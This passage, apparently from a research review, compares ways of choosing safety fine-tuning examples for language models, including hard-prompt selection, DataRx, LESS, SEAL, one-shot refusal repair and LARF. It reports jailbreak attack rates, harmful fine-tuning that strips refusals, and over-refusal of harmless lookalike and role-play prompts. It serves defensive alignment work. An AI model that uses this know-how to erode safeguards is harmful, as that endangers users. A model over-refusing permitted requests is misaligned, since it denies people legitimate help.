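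5. Sort the prompts by failure rate and train with LoRA on the hardest half, or train on a random half of the same 2,388.

Each prompt had the same answer in every training set, so differences in answer quality can't explain the results. For the mixed sets, Gupta and colleagues alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of benign prompts that resembled them, each paired with a helpful answer from the model itself.

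| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: lookalikes refused | 8B: plain harmless refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: lookalikes refused | 3B: plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
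| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without lookalikes, both halves lowered attack success so much that selection could hardly make a difference, and both made the model useless for role-play prompts. With lookalikes, hard selection cut attack success by a further 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model, but the 8B model also refused 19.0 points more of the lookalikes. For the 8B model, hard selection is better only if the developer would accept about seven points more refused lookalikes for each point cut from attack success.

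A developer who selects at random could also lower attack success by mixing in fewer lookalikes. A straight line between the two random results for the 8B model gives a refusal rate of about 58% on lookalikes at an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 49% for hard selection. The corresponding figures for the 3B model are 75% and 66%. This suggests that hard selection offers a slightly better trade-off as well as a different one. The advantage would shrink if the first few lookalikes account for most of the drop in refusals, because the true curve would then lie below the straight line.

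The evidence that hard selection lowers attack success more than random selection is moderate. The difference appears on both models and on a second test of disguised prompts, where the rates were 2.9% for hard selection and 4.4% for random on the 8B model, and 1.8% and 3.8% on the 3B model. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning can change these rates a lot even without safety examples. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 3B model on only ordinary harmless prompts, its attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% at one checkpoint and was 15.7% at a later one. The hard set was also ordered from hardest to easiest, while the random set was in random order, so the comparison partly tests the effect of training order.

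Two features of the design make the contrast weaker than it sounds. A random half of the pool contains about half of the prompts in the hardest half, so the two sets of 1,194 prompts share roughly 600. The random half also comes from a pool that already excludes prompts the model never failed on, which would make up about 52% of a random draw from the original 5,000. Filtering out those prompts may matter more than ranking the rest, but Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the filter's effect.

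The result also doesn't show which prompts to choose with a budget of 100. The hardest half of the 8B pool included prompts with failure rates as low as about 9%, and the published distribution implies that failure rates averaged roughly 38% in that half and 21% in the whole pool. The hardest 100 prompts would all have failure rates of at least 80%, a much more extreme selection than the one tested.

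Scoring took 320,000 answers per model and three verdicts on each. A developer looking only for serious failures needs far fewer answers. Eight answers per prompt will reveal at least one failure on 99.6% of the prompts that the model fails half the time, but will miss 43% of those it fails 10% of the time.

### Comparing the model's own answer with the reference

DataRx, the selection method of Zhang and colleagues, needs only one answer per prompt. They studied cases where developers fine-tune a model for a task such as mathematics or translation and unintentionally weaken its refusals. To counter this, the researchers mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per run.

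To test the effect of difficulty directly, the researchers first gave three models harmful prompts from a safety dataset called Aegis. They sorted the prompts into "easy" ones, which the model refused, and "hard" ones, which it answered harmfully. Then they replaced every reference answer with the same one-sentence refusal, so that the two training sets differed only in their prompts. Training on the hard set gave lower attack success rates than training on the easy set for all three models.

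The full method replaces this two-way split with a continuous score based on hidden states:

1. Collect 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, drawn from 20 kinds of harm.
2. At each layer $l$, average the hidden states of each group to get a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$.
3. Have the model answer every candidate prompt.
4. For the prompt with its reference answer, and again for the prompt with the model's own answer, compute how much closer the hidden state $h^l$ is to the refusal centre:

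$$s^l = \cos(h^l, C_r^l)-\cos(h^l, C_c^l)$$

5. Subtract the value for the model's own answer from the value for the reference answer, average over all layers, and take the examples with the largest differences.

One high-scoring prompt asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The reference answer refuses and scores 0.14. The model's own answer calls the question "thought-provoking" before warning that defacement is illegal, and it scores −0.10, a difference of 0.24. For a prompt about robbing the Louvre, which the model already refuses, the difference is −0.02.

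The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven tasks and three safety tests. The category-balanced and typical refusals follow the methods of Pham and colleagues from the previous section.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Qwen 2.5, BeaverTails | Mistral, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen 2.5, Aegis | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
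| Random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Category-balanced refusals | 27.89 | 22.65 | 71.72 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 32.90 |
| Typical refusals | 31.13 | 27.68 | 69.43 | 6.81 | 7.74 | 32.65 |
| DataRx | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

The headline fall from 59.23% to 13.70% for Llama 3 greatly overstates the value of selection, because randomly chosen BeaverTails examples made the model much less safe than no safety data at all. Some BeaverTails answers are themselves harmful. For example, the reference answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food starts to explain how. DataRx selects only from refusals, whereas the random draw includes all answers. Category-balanced refusals are a fairer comparison, and DataRx beats them by 14.2 points. On Aegis, which has cleaner answers, DataRx beats random selection by 3.2 points and balanced refusals by 1.7.

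A separate test with 100 safety examples supports looking at the model's own answer. Ranking by the reference answer alone gave Llama 3 an average attack success rate of 3.36% with Aegis and 6.74% with BeaverTails. Ranking by the difference gave 0.67% and 3.22%, and also did better on the other two models. The size of the gains is less certain, because another comparison in the same paper gives 17.19% instead of 13.70% for what appears to be the same setting.

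Accuracy on the seven tasks generally stayed within about two points, but over-refusal is a problem here too. Zhang and colleagues measured it on XSTest for models trained on one set of mathematics problems, and it generally rose as attack success fell. They report these results only as charts, so it is hard to tell whether DataRx causes more or less over-refusal than random selection at the same attack success rate. DataRx selects only refusals, so a developer will probably need benign lookalikes too.

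### Why hard prompts can win at small budgets

DataRx seems to contradict the prediction that small budgets favour easy examples. It used fewer than about 100 safety examples per run, yet the prompts the model got wrong were the better choice. Perhaps a model with earlier safety training has already learned the easy cases, so it behaves like one trained on plenty of data.

The example gradient shows how this could work. In a simple model that either refuses or complies, training on a refusal changes the weights in proportion to $1-r$, where $r$ is the current probability of refusing. Suppose an aligned model refuses a plain phishing request with probability 0.99 and the same request in cipher with probability 0.5. The factor $1-r$ is 0.01 for the plain request and 0.5 for the cipher request, so training on the cipher request changes the weights 50 times as much, all else being equal. An unaligned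 model might refuse them with probabilities 0.05 and 0.02, which gives factors of 0.95 and 0.98. These are nearly equal, so the better prompt is the one that improves answers to more of the other requests, which will usually be the plain one.

The theory in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* is compatible with this account. It treats the model that produces the training answers as a labeller. It proves that, with plentiful data and an excellent selector, keeping hard examples is best if the labeller is excellent and keeping easy ones is best if it is poor. The paper applies this to competition mathematics. On a test where the base model was already fairly capable, training on 1,000 curated problems gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the 59,000 problems they came from. On the hardest questions, where the base model scored 1.0%, larger datasets generally did better. Accuracy was 28.4%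 with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000, 47.9% with 114,000 and 64.9% with a million. But neither this theory nor the one in *Hard Way, The Only Way* covers a student that starts close to the right answer. In the second theory, the best subset when data is plentiful is the $2N$ hardest examples, where $N$ is the number of input features. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that would be 8,192 examples, so the theory can't be applied literally to a budget of 100.

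The DataRx results offer a rough test of this explanation because the three models differed in safety before fine-tuning. Mistral initially gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one test, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen 2.5. If the explanation is right, choosing the model's failures should help Mistral least. Relative to typical refusals, DataRx reduced attack success by 56% on both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with BeaverTails, and by 37% and 40% with Aegis. On Mistral the reductions were only 10% and 8%, as predicted, although Mistral may simply need more than 100 examples for any method to make much difference. The explanation also fits the experiment by Pham and colleagues, in which typical refusals beat random ones at small budgets on a model that was initially unsafe.

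Reasoning models provide more direct evidence that a model can learn to recognise a harmful request and still answer it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to predict refusal from hidden states. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal was high during most of the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. They selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from a pool of 40,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples reduced attack success on one test of plain harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0%. Training on the whole pool reduced it to 2.5%. The result suggests that little training is needed when the model already detects the harm, but it is weak evidence for the selection method because there was no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples.

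Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) compared hard and random training sets in *UnsafeChain*, using three reasoning models with weak safety training. They collected 13,604 prompts, including some mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite unsafe answers from the 8B model. The hard set contained 1,000 prompts that the 8B model had got wrong, and the random set contained 1,000 drawn at random from the full collection. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak and from StrongReject, a set of requests that models should refuse.

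| Training data | 8B: WildJailbreak | 8B: StrongReject | 7B: WildJailbreak | 7B: StrongReject | 1.5B: WildJailbreak | 1.5B: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 31.6 | 60.8 | 32.0 | 38.4 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 random | 65.6 | 35.0 | 61.6 | 26.0 | 37.2 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 hard | 73.6 | 44.0 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 9.0 |
| All 13,604 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 74.8 | 58.0 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

Hard prompts helped the 8B model, made little difference to the 7B model, and did nothing for the 1.5B model, which became much safer only with the full dataset. This again fits the idea that a weaker model needs more data. But the hard prompts were ones the 8B model had failed on, so the other two models may have gained less because they fail on different prompts. The hard set also contained 126 StrongReject prompts, compared with about 16 expected in a random draw, which probably explains part of the gain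 on that test. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 250 test prompts from WildJailbreak and 100 from StrongReject.

The apparent conflict also comes partly from two meanings of "easy". Zhang and colleagues use it for prompts the model already refuses, whereas in the earlier prediction it meant prompts typical of the model's remaining failures. A plain request for a phishing email can be typical even if an unaligned model fails on it every time. Most of the evidence here therefore supports dropping prompts the model already handles. None of these experiments compared typical and unusual prompts from a fixed set of failures at a budget of 50 to 200, so the prediction remains untested in that case.

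*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training on hard problems outside safety with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem, so a problem the model always gets right provides no training signal. Gupta and colleagues excluded prompts with a failure rate of zero for much the same reason.

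### Wrong labels, judge errors, outliers and duplicates

Selecting the prompts with the highest failure rates also selects for mistakes in the data. Suppose a dataset labels a request for a villain's threatening monologue as harmful. The model writes the monologue and the judge flags it every time, so the prompt ranks at the top, and training on a refusal teaches the model to refuse fiction. The theory in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* shows why this problem is worst among hard examples. If the labeller's boundary between harmful and harmless is slightly off, the mislabelled prompts are the ones between that boundary and the correct one, and most of them will be hard to classify.

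Random judge errors can put a prompt that the model always handles safely into Gupta and colleagues' pool, but they are unlikely to put it in the hardest half. If a panel of judges wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, such a prompt has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in 64 answers, which is enough to enter the pool. Its chance of six or more, roughly the level needed to reach the hardest half, is below 1 in 10,000. On the 8B model, 39% of the easier half had exactly one answer in 64 flagged as harmful, so some of these prompts may be false alarms. The hardest half may have done better partly because it contained fewer of them. A judge that misreads the same prompt every time is a bigger problem, because taking 64 answers only makes the wrong score look more reliable.

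Such errors are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance under the conditions of typical attack tests. Judges are less reliable when they grade answers from models other than those used to validate them, and some attacks seem successful mainly because judges wrongly flag harmless answers as harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at detecting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Selection by failure rate could therefore miss real failures in financial advice while the average score still improves. Gupta and colleagues used the same three judges to choose the prompts and to measure attack success, so an error shared by all three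 would affect both. The simplest protection is to read every selected prompt and a few of the model's answers to each, which a developer with a budget of 100 can do.

Outliers are a bigger problem when selecting by disagreement than by failure rate. Copies of a model may disagree on garbled text just because none has learned anything about it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the disagreement score measures uncertainty about the model's parameters and doesn't account for which inputs the developer cares about. Failure rate has a milder version of this weakness, since a bizarre prompt that fails 90% of the time outranks a common one that fails 40% of the time, even if users send the common one 1,000 times as often and it causes far more harm.

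Duplicates are a problem for any score that rates prompts one at a time. Fifty versions of the same successful role-play trick may all have failure rates near 100%. BatchBALD, a method described in *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), avoids this for disagreement by scoring the whole batch jointly:

$$H(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for prompt $i$ and $H$ is the joint entropy. In the earlier example, the Hausa phishing prompt scores 0.40 bits. A second version on which the two copies behave the same way adds only 0.27 bits, because the first outcome has already given some evidence about which copy is right.

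Neither DataRx nor the ranking by Gupta and colleagues includes a correction of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of safety data from Aegis, attack success sometimes rose, and they suspect that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk. Gupta and colleagues suggest considering how severe and varied a prompt's harmful answers are. It would be simpler to give each harm category a quota and rank prompts by failure rate within each category. Zhang and colleagues compared category balance with the hidden-state score but did not test them together, so the value of combining them is still unknown.

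## Selecting by gradients and hidden states

Fifty versions of the same role-play trick waste a budget because training on any one of them changes the model in nearly the same way. Wording is a poor guide to which examples will have the same effect. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for training data that would help a model answer a Bengali question about a passage. Methods that compared word counts or hidden states picked Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Comparing the examples' gradients found an English example that also asked a question about a passage.

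For each weight matrix, the gradient at one token is the product of the matrix's input and the error that training passes back to it. Two prompts with no words in common can therefore have nearly identical gradients. Suppose one user asks for a threatening text message, another asks for a fake invoice, and the model begins both answers with "Sure". If its hidden states at that point are similar, training it to refuse either request changes its weights in almost the same way.

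### Matching a target gradient

Let $g(z)$ be the example gradient of $z$. One training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

Training on $z$ also helps with $z'$ if the dot product is positive, and hurts performance on $z'$ if it is negative. To choose safety examples, a developer could let $z'$ be a set of harmful prompts with the desired refusals and look for candidates whose gradients match theirs.

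A gradient contains one number per trainable parameter, which is too many to store for every candidate. LESS uses LoRA to train less than 2% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, or at most about 135 million. It then applies a random projection, which replaces each gradient with 8,192 sums. Each sum adds some of the gradient's entries and subtracts the others, following its own random pattern. LESS uses the same patterns for every gradient, so similar gradients stay similar. When the cosine similarity between two gradients is near zero, the projection typically changes it by about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011.

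The full method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy after each pass.
2. For each saved copy $i$, compute and project the update $\Gamma_i(z)$ that each candidate would cause. This is the step taken by Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's gradient using earlier gradients.
3. For each part $j$ of the target task, average the projected gradients of a few sample questions to get $\bar g_i^{(j)}$.
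4. Take the candidates with the highest scores, where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in pass $i$:

$$\text{score}(z)=\max_j\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\cos\big(\bar g_i^{(j)},\,\Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

Cosine similarity corrects a bias towards short answers, which tend to have larger gradients when the loss is averaged over tokens. With a dot product, the method would favour one-line refusals over longer ones.

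Xia and colleagues used LESS to select 5% of about 270,000 examples. After training on the selected examples, Llama 2 7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three tests than after training on a random 5%. On one of the tests, the gain for the 13-billion-parameter version was 0.6 points. Each set contained about 13,500 examples, and the selection targeted ordinary abilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well LESS would work with 100 refusals.

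Nayak and colleagues tested whether gradients are a better measure of similarity. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target task and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. When they measured distance with LESS gradients, the loss on the target questions rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. When they used hidden states or embeddings, distance barely predicted the loss. But in the nearest band, examples chosen by embeddings gave better test scores than those chosen by gradients on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Loss on a refusal is likewise only an indirect measure of attack success, since a model can assign a low probability to the exact reference wording and still refuse.

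### Separating safety gains from capability loss

Matching a safety target doesn't account for how the update affects the model's other abilities. Suppose a model has two parameters. A step in the direction $s=(1,0)$ lowers the loss on harmful test prompts fastest, and a step in the direction $c=(-0.6,\,0.8)$ lowers the loss on mathematics fastest. Any update $u$ splits into the part $(u\cdot c)\,c$, which lies along $c$, and a remainder that has no first-order effect on the mathematics loss. The table applies this split to three refusals whose updates all have length 1.

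| Refusal and its update | Total safety gain | Gain from the remainder | Gain from the overlapping part | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, $(1,\,0)$ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.60 |
| Burglary, $(0.8,\,0.6)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax fraud, $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 | −0.96 |

Scoring only by the safety target ranks the phishing refusal first and the others equal. But the burglary refusal gives 80% of the largest possible gain without hurting mathematics, while most of the tax refusal's gain comes from the part that hurts mathematics. Weighting capability loss by $\lambda$, as in the opening section, changes the score to $u\cdot s+\lambda\,u\cdot c$. The phishing refusal then ranks first only if $\lambda$ is below one third.

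This score can underestimate the damage. If earlier training has brought the loss on mathematics close to its minimum, the capability gradient is almost zero, and so is a dot product with it. But moving away from the minimum still raises the loss, roughly in proportion to the square of the distance.

### Choosing a batch by size and spread

LESS scores candidates one at a time, so it can select near-duplicates. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, introduced a method called BADGE that favours large gradients pointing in different directions. They designed it for classifiers with unknown labels:

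1. For each candidate $x$, find the model's most likely label, $\hat y$.
2. Compute the last-layer gradient as if that label were correct. The part for label $i$ is $\big(p_i-\mathbf 1[i=\hat y]\big)\,h(x)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability, $h(x)$ is the input to the last layer, and the bracket equals 1 for the predicted label and 0 otherwise.
3. Draw one example. Then draw each further example with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.
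4. Get the labels, retrain and repeat.

Step 3 gives results very close to sampling batches in proportion to a determinant, as in optimal design, but runs much faster. In tests on image and tabular data, BADGE generally matched or beat the best competing method. It did about as well as diversity methods when labels were few, and about as well as uncertainty methods in later rounds.

For refusals, the guess in step 1 would be a mistake. If a model with only two labels, "comply" and "refuse", complies with a cipher request 95% of the time, the guess would be "comply". The gradient for that guess has length $0.07\,\lVert h(x)\rVert$, so BADGE would tend to skip the request, as uncertainty sampling does. With the known label, "refuse", the length is $1.34\,\lVert h(x)\rVert$. Using the known label also fixes a weakness of log-determinant selection on embeddings, because prompts that the model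 already refuses have gradients close to zero.

Suppose two phishing refusals have gradients $(3,\,0)$ and $(2.9,\,0.3)$, a burglary refusal has $(0,\,2)$, and a prompt that the model already refuses has $(0.1,\,0.1)$. After the first phishing refusal is chosen, the squared distances from it are 0.1 for the second phishing refusal, 13 for the burglary refusal and 8.4 for the already refused prompt. The second phishing refusal is very unlikely to be selected next, but the already refused prompt has a 39% chance, even though it is useless for training. In a pool with thousands of such prompts, one of them would almost certainly be selected next. The others would then be close to a chosen example, so this wastes only about one place in the budget.

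Large gradients are less desirable in ordinary task data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) removes high-gradient task examples because they do the most to undo earlier safety training. It first drops examples with extreme losses, which leaves about 68% of candidates, and then keeps those with gradient lengths closest to the median. Attack success on Qwen3-4B was 2.7% at a selection ratio of 0.1, 6.0% at 0.2 and 5.5% at 0.4.

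Gradients can also help with bad labels, which were a problem for selection by difficulty. In a reinforcement learning test that mixed corrupted problems into the pool, *GradAlign* (2026) selected problems by comparing their gradients with those of trusted validation problems. Its selection had the smallest share of corrupted problems of any method tested. Selecting problems that the model solved about half the time produced a set that was over 80% corrupted, because the corrupted problems happened to have pass rates near 50%.

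### Why first-order estimates weaken

The dot product estimates the effect of one small training step. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(1-w)^2$, the parameter $w$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2. The formula predicts that one step will lower the loss by 0.2, and the loss actually falls by 0.18. Over ten steps it predicts a fall of 2.0, although the loss starts at only 0.5. The gradient shrinks as the model learns, and an estimate made at the start doesn't account for this. For the same reason, LESS gives two identical refusals the same score and counts their benefit twice.

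Gradients change direction during training too, and how they change depends on which examples the developer selects. The short training run at the start of LESS is a partial answer to this circular problem. Averaged over the three tests, random selection scored 46.0. LESS scored 49.3 with gradients from four saved copies, 47.8 with one copy, and 46.2 with gradients from the original model. (The last version also used plain gradients instead of Adam's steps.)

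A run on 100 refusals moves the parameters less than a run on 13,500 examples, so estimates made at the start should stay more accurate. But a developer with so few examples may have none to spare for a preliminary run.

### Learning which examples to keep

Bilevel selection avoids relying on a single early estimate by adjusting the examples' weights while the model trains. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used it to filter task data that might contain harmful answers. Each of the $N$ task examples $z_i$ gets a weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, and the method looks for weights that produce a model with low loss on $M$ safe examples:

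$$\min_\omega \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z^{\text{safe}}_m\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

Solving the inner problem afresh for every set of weights would be far too slow, so SEAL updates the weights and the model together:

1. Start from a model with safety training, and make a second copy of it.
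2. Draw one safe example and one task example.
3. Update the main model on both, with the task example scaled by its weight. Update the copy on the task example alone.
4. Lower the task example's weight if the main model fits it worse than the copy does, which suggests that it conflicts with the safe data. Raise the weight if the main model fits it better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then fine-tune the original model on the examples with the highest weights.

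In their experiments, Shen and colleagues saved memory by dropping the copy and using the main model's loss in step 4 instead. This shortcut may also penalise harmless examples that are hard to fit.

The task data for the SEAL experiments combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared answers to harmful prompts from Llama 3 8B models trained on part of this data with answers from a model trained on all of it. It preferred the model trained on the 80% that SEAL ranked highest in 69.3% of comparisons, and the model trained on a random 80% in 56.3%. SEAL's advantage disappeared when only 20% of the data was kept. With that amount, SEAL improved the safety win rate of Merlinite, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which small model had learned the weights, while random selection improved it by 15.2. Keeping fewer examples probably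 protects the model by itself, because the model trains on fewer harmful examples. SEAL chooses which task data to keep, so these results provide little evidence about which refusals to add.

### Recovering safety from one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues applied bilevel selection to refusals. They damaged safety-trained models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then selected one refusal from a pool of 256 and trained the damaged models on it for ten passes. The refusal was a two-sentence answer declining to explain how to bypass system security checks. The table gives attack success rates.

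| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Increasing the harmful set to 1,000 examples hardly changed the recovery, with final rates of 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. Recovery also worked when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the same question about security checks. The fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 required at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten.

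The choice of example mattered, but less than one might expect. Harmful fine-tuning had raised attack success on Llama 2 7B to 95.2%. Training on one refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, compared with 3.0% for fraud, 12.4% for hate and violence, and 16.4% for malware. The average across 11 categories was 7.4%. Three refusals of general requests, such as "How can I cause damage?", gave 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. Each category had only one example, so the ranking may reflect wording as much as subject.

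The repair barely changed the models' ordinary abilities. In models trained on harmful examples mixed with mathematics problems, it left Llama's accuracy at 84.7% and lowered Mistral's from 51.2% to 51.1%. Using more refusals improved safety little further and noticeably reduced performance on a database task. None of the reported utility tests uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the effect on over-refusal is unclear.

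Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the shape of the safety gradient. They broke each layer's gradient into independent directions and found that the largest 20 accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. Some of this concentration would appear with any short text, because the gradient of one example for a weight matrix can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens. The overlap between examples is more informative. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the whole pool by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. But without the same measurement for an unrelated text, such as a recipe, it is hard to say how much of this overlap is specific to safety.

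Changing the parameters directly along the 20 largest directions restored refusals without further training. When the change was more than 1.2 times its normal size, the models began to refuse many harmless requests.

### Restoring old behaviour or teaching it

The training seems to have restored old behaviour much more than it taught new behaviour. Each model ended near its own starting point, and Mistral, the least safe at the start, was also the least safe at the end. If the example had taught safety from scratch, the final rates probably wouldn't follow the original ones. Mistral ended 7.2 points below its original rate, though, so the training may also have taught it a little new safety behaviour.

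The content of the example also mattered surprisingly little. In one alternative, taken from a public dataset, the user says "Tell me something bad" and the answer is "I don't understand what you're asking for." This exchange doesn't indicate what is harmful or why, yet it reduced attack success to 0.0% on both Llama models. It probably restored a tendency to refuse that harmful fine-tuning had suppressed but not erased.

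A model without earlier safety training has no such habit to recover. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on general conversations, and 63.3% of its answers to harmful prompts were then harmful. This rate fell to 21.7% when they added 1,000 random safety examples to the training data, 6.7% with 5,000, and 3.3% with about 7,700. Training the same base model on the single refusal would test the explanation most directly, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

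Earlier safety training can't explain every difference, because the DataRx experiments used about 100 safety examples on models that had already been through such training. Those examples made up only 1% of the training data, so the other 99% kept changing the model's behavior in other ways. In *Safety at One Shot*, the model was trained on the refusal after the damage, with no other data mixed in. The tests may matter too, since Gupta and colleagues measured success on disguised prompts, while the one-example experiments mostly used plain requests. A developer repairing a model that was once safe should try a single general refusal first, then test the model on disguised prompts and benign lookalikes before paying for more examples.

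### Finding ordinary examples that weaken safety

A developer can also protect a model by removing harmful influences from its other training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used hidden states to find apparently harmless examples that weaken refusals. Their method, LARF, has three steps:

1. Strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by 10% or 20%, count how many borderline prompts the model refuses, and choose the layer where the count changes most. This was layer 13 in Llama 3 and layer 18 in Qwen 2.5.
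2. At that layer, average the hidden states of harmful prompts with harmful answers to get $r_{\text{unsafe}}$, and those of the same prompts with refusals to get $r_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Score each training example, with hidden state $r$, by $\cos(r,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,r_{\text{safe}})$. A high score marks a likely threat to safety.

Gradient matching scores examples by comparing the gradients of each answer's first ten tokens with those of safe and harmful references. To test this and other methods, researchers trained models on the 1,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset that each method rated most dangerous. A higher attack success rate meant the method was better at finding damaging data.

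| Training data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | GPU-hours to score Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | – |
| Random 1,000 | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.0% | – |
| Flagged by SEAL | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 48 |
| Flagged by gradient matching | 35.0% | 12.5% | 24.5% | 12 |
| Flagged by LARF | 35.5% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 0.5 |

LARF was the most consistent method and by far the quickest. Gradient matching worked nearly as well on Llama 3 but did worse than random selection on Llama 3.1.

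Removing the flagged data helped less than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples of coding, medical or mathematics data and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. Attack success was an average of 2.7 points lower than when they removed 2,000 at random, across nine combinations of model and task. The reductions ranged from 0 to 6 points, and task performance stayed within about one point of the random baseline.

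Many of the flagged examples were long lists. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 had a point-by-point format, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in Alpaca. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters without using any harmful references, and found that training a model on 100 examples from a cluster of lists did more damage than training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. A simple check for long lists might therefore catch some of what LARF catches.

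Discarding whole examples also throws away useful material. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that one answer can contain both helpful and damaging tokens. They train one reference model on harmful data and another on good task data, then skip the tokens that the first model predicts much better than the second. A cruder method, skipping the first five tokens of every answer, also improved safety but made the model worse at the task.

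### Similarity between safety data and later fine-tuning

A developer who expects users to fine-tune the model further may want safety examples whose effect will last. Hsiung and colleagues used hidden states to measure how similar safety examples were to the later task data, then selected sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples that were most similar, least similar, or random. They trained base Llama 2 models on each set along with general conversations, then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries.

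In all eight comparisons across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the least similar examples led to a smaller share of harmful answers than random ones did. The difference ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points and averaged 4.7. The headline difference of 10.33 points is between the least and most similar sets of 5,000 examples, for the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on dialogue summaries. When the later data was deliberately harmful, the least similar set did not reliably protect the models, and all the 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time unless the researchers added another defence.

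This seems to conflict with the SPARD experiment, where safety examples that were both varied and similar to the task data worked best. But SPARD used its safety examples during task training to correct the model as it drifted, while Hsiung and colleagues used theirs beforehand. Similar examples may be good at countering damage as it happens but easier to overwrite later.

### Computing cost and transfer between models

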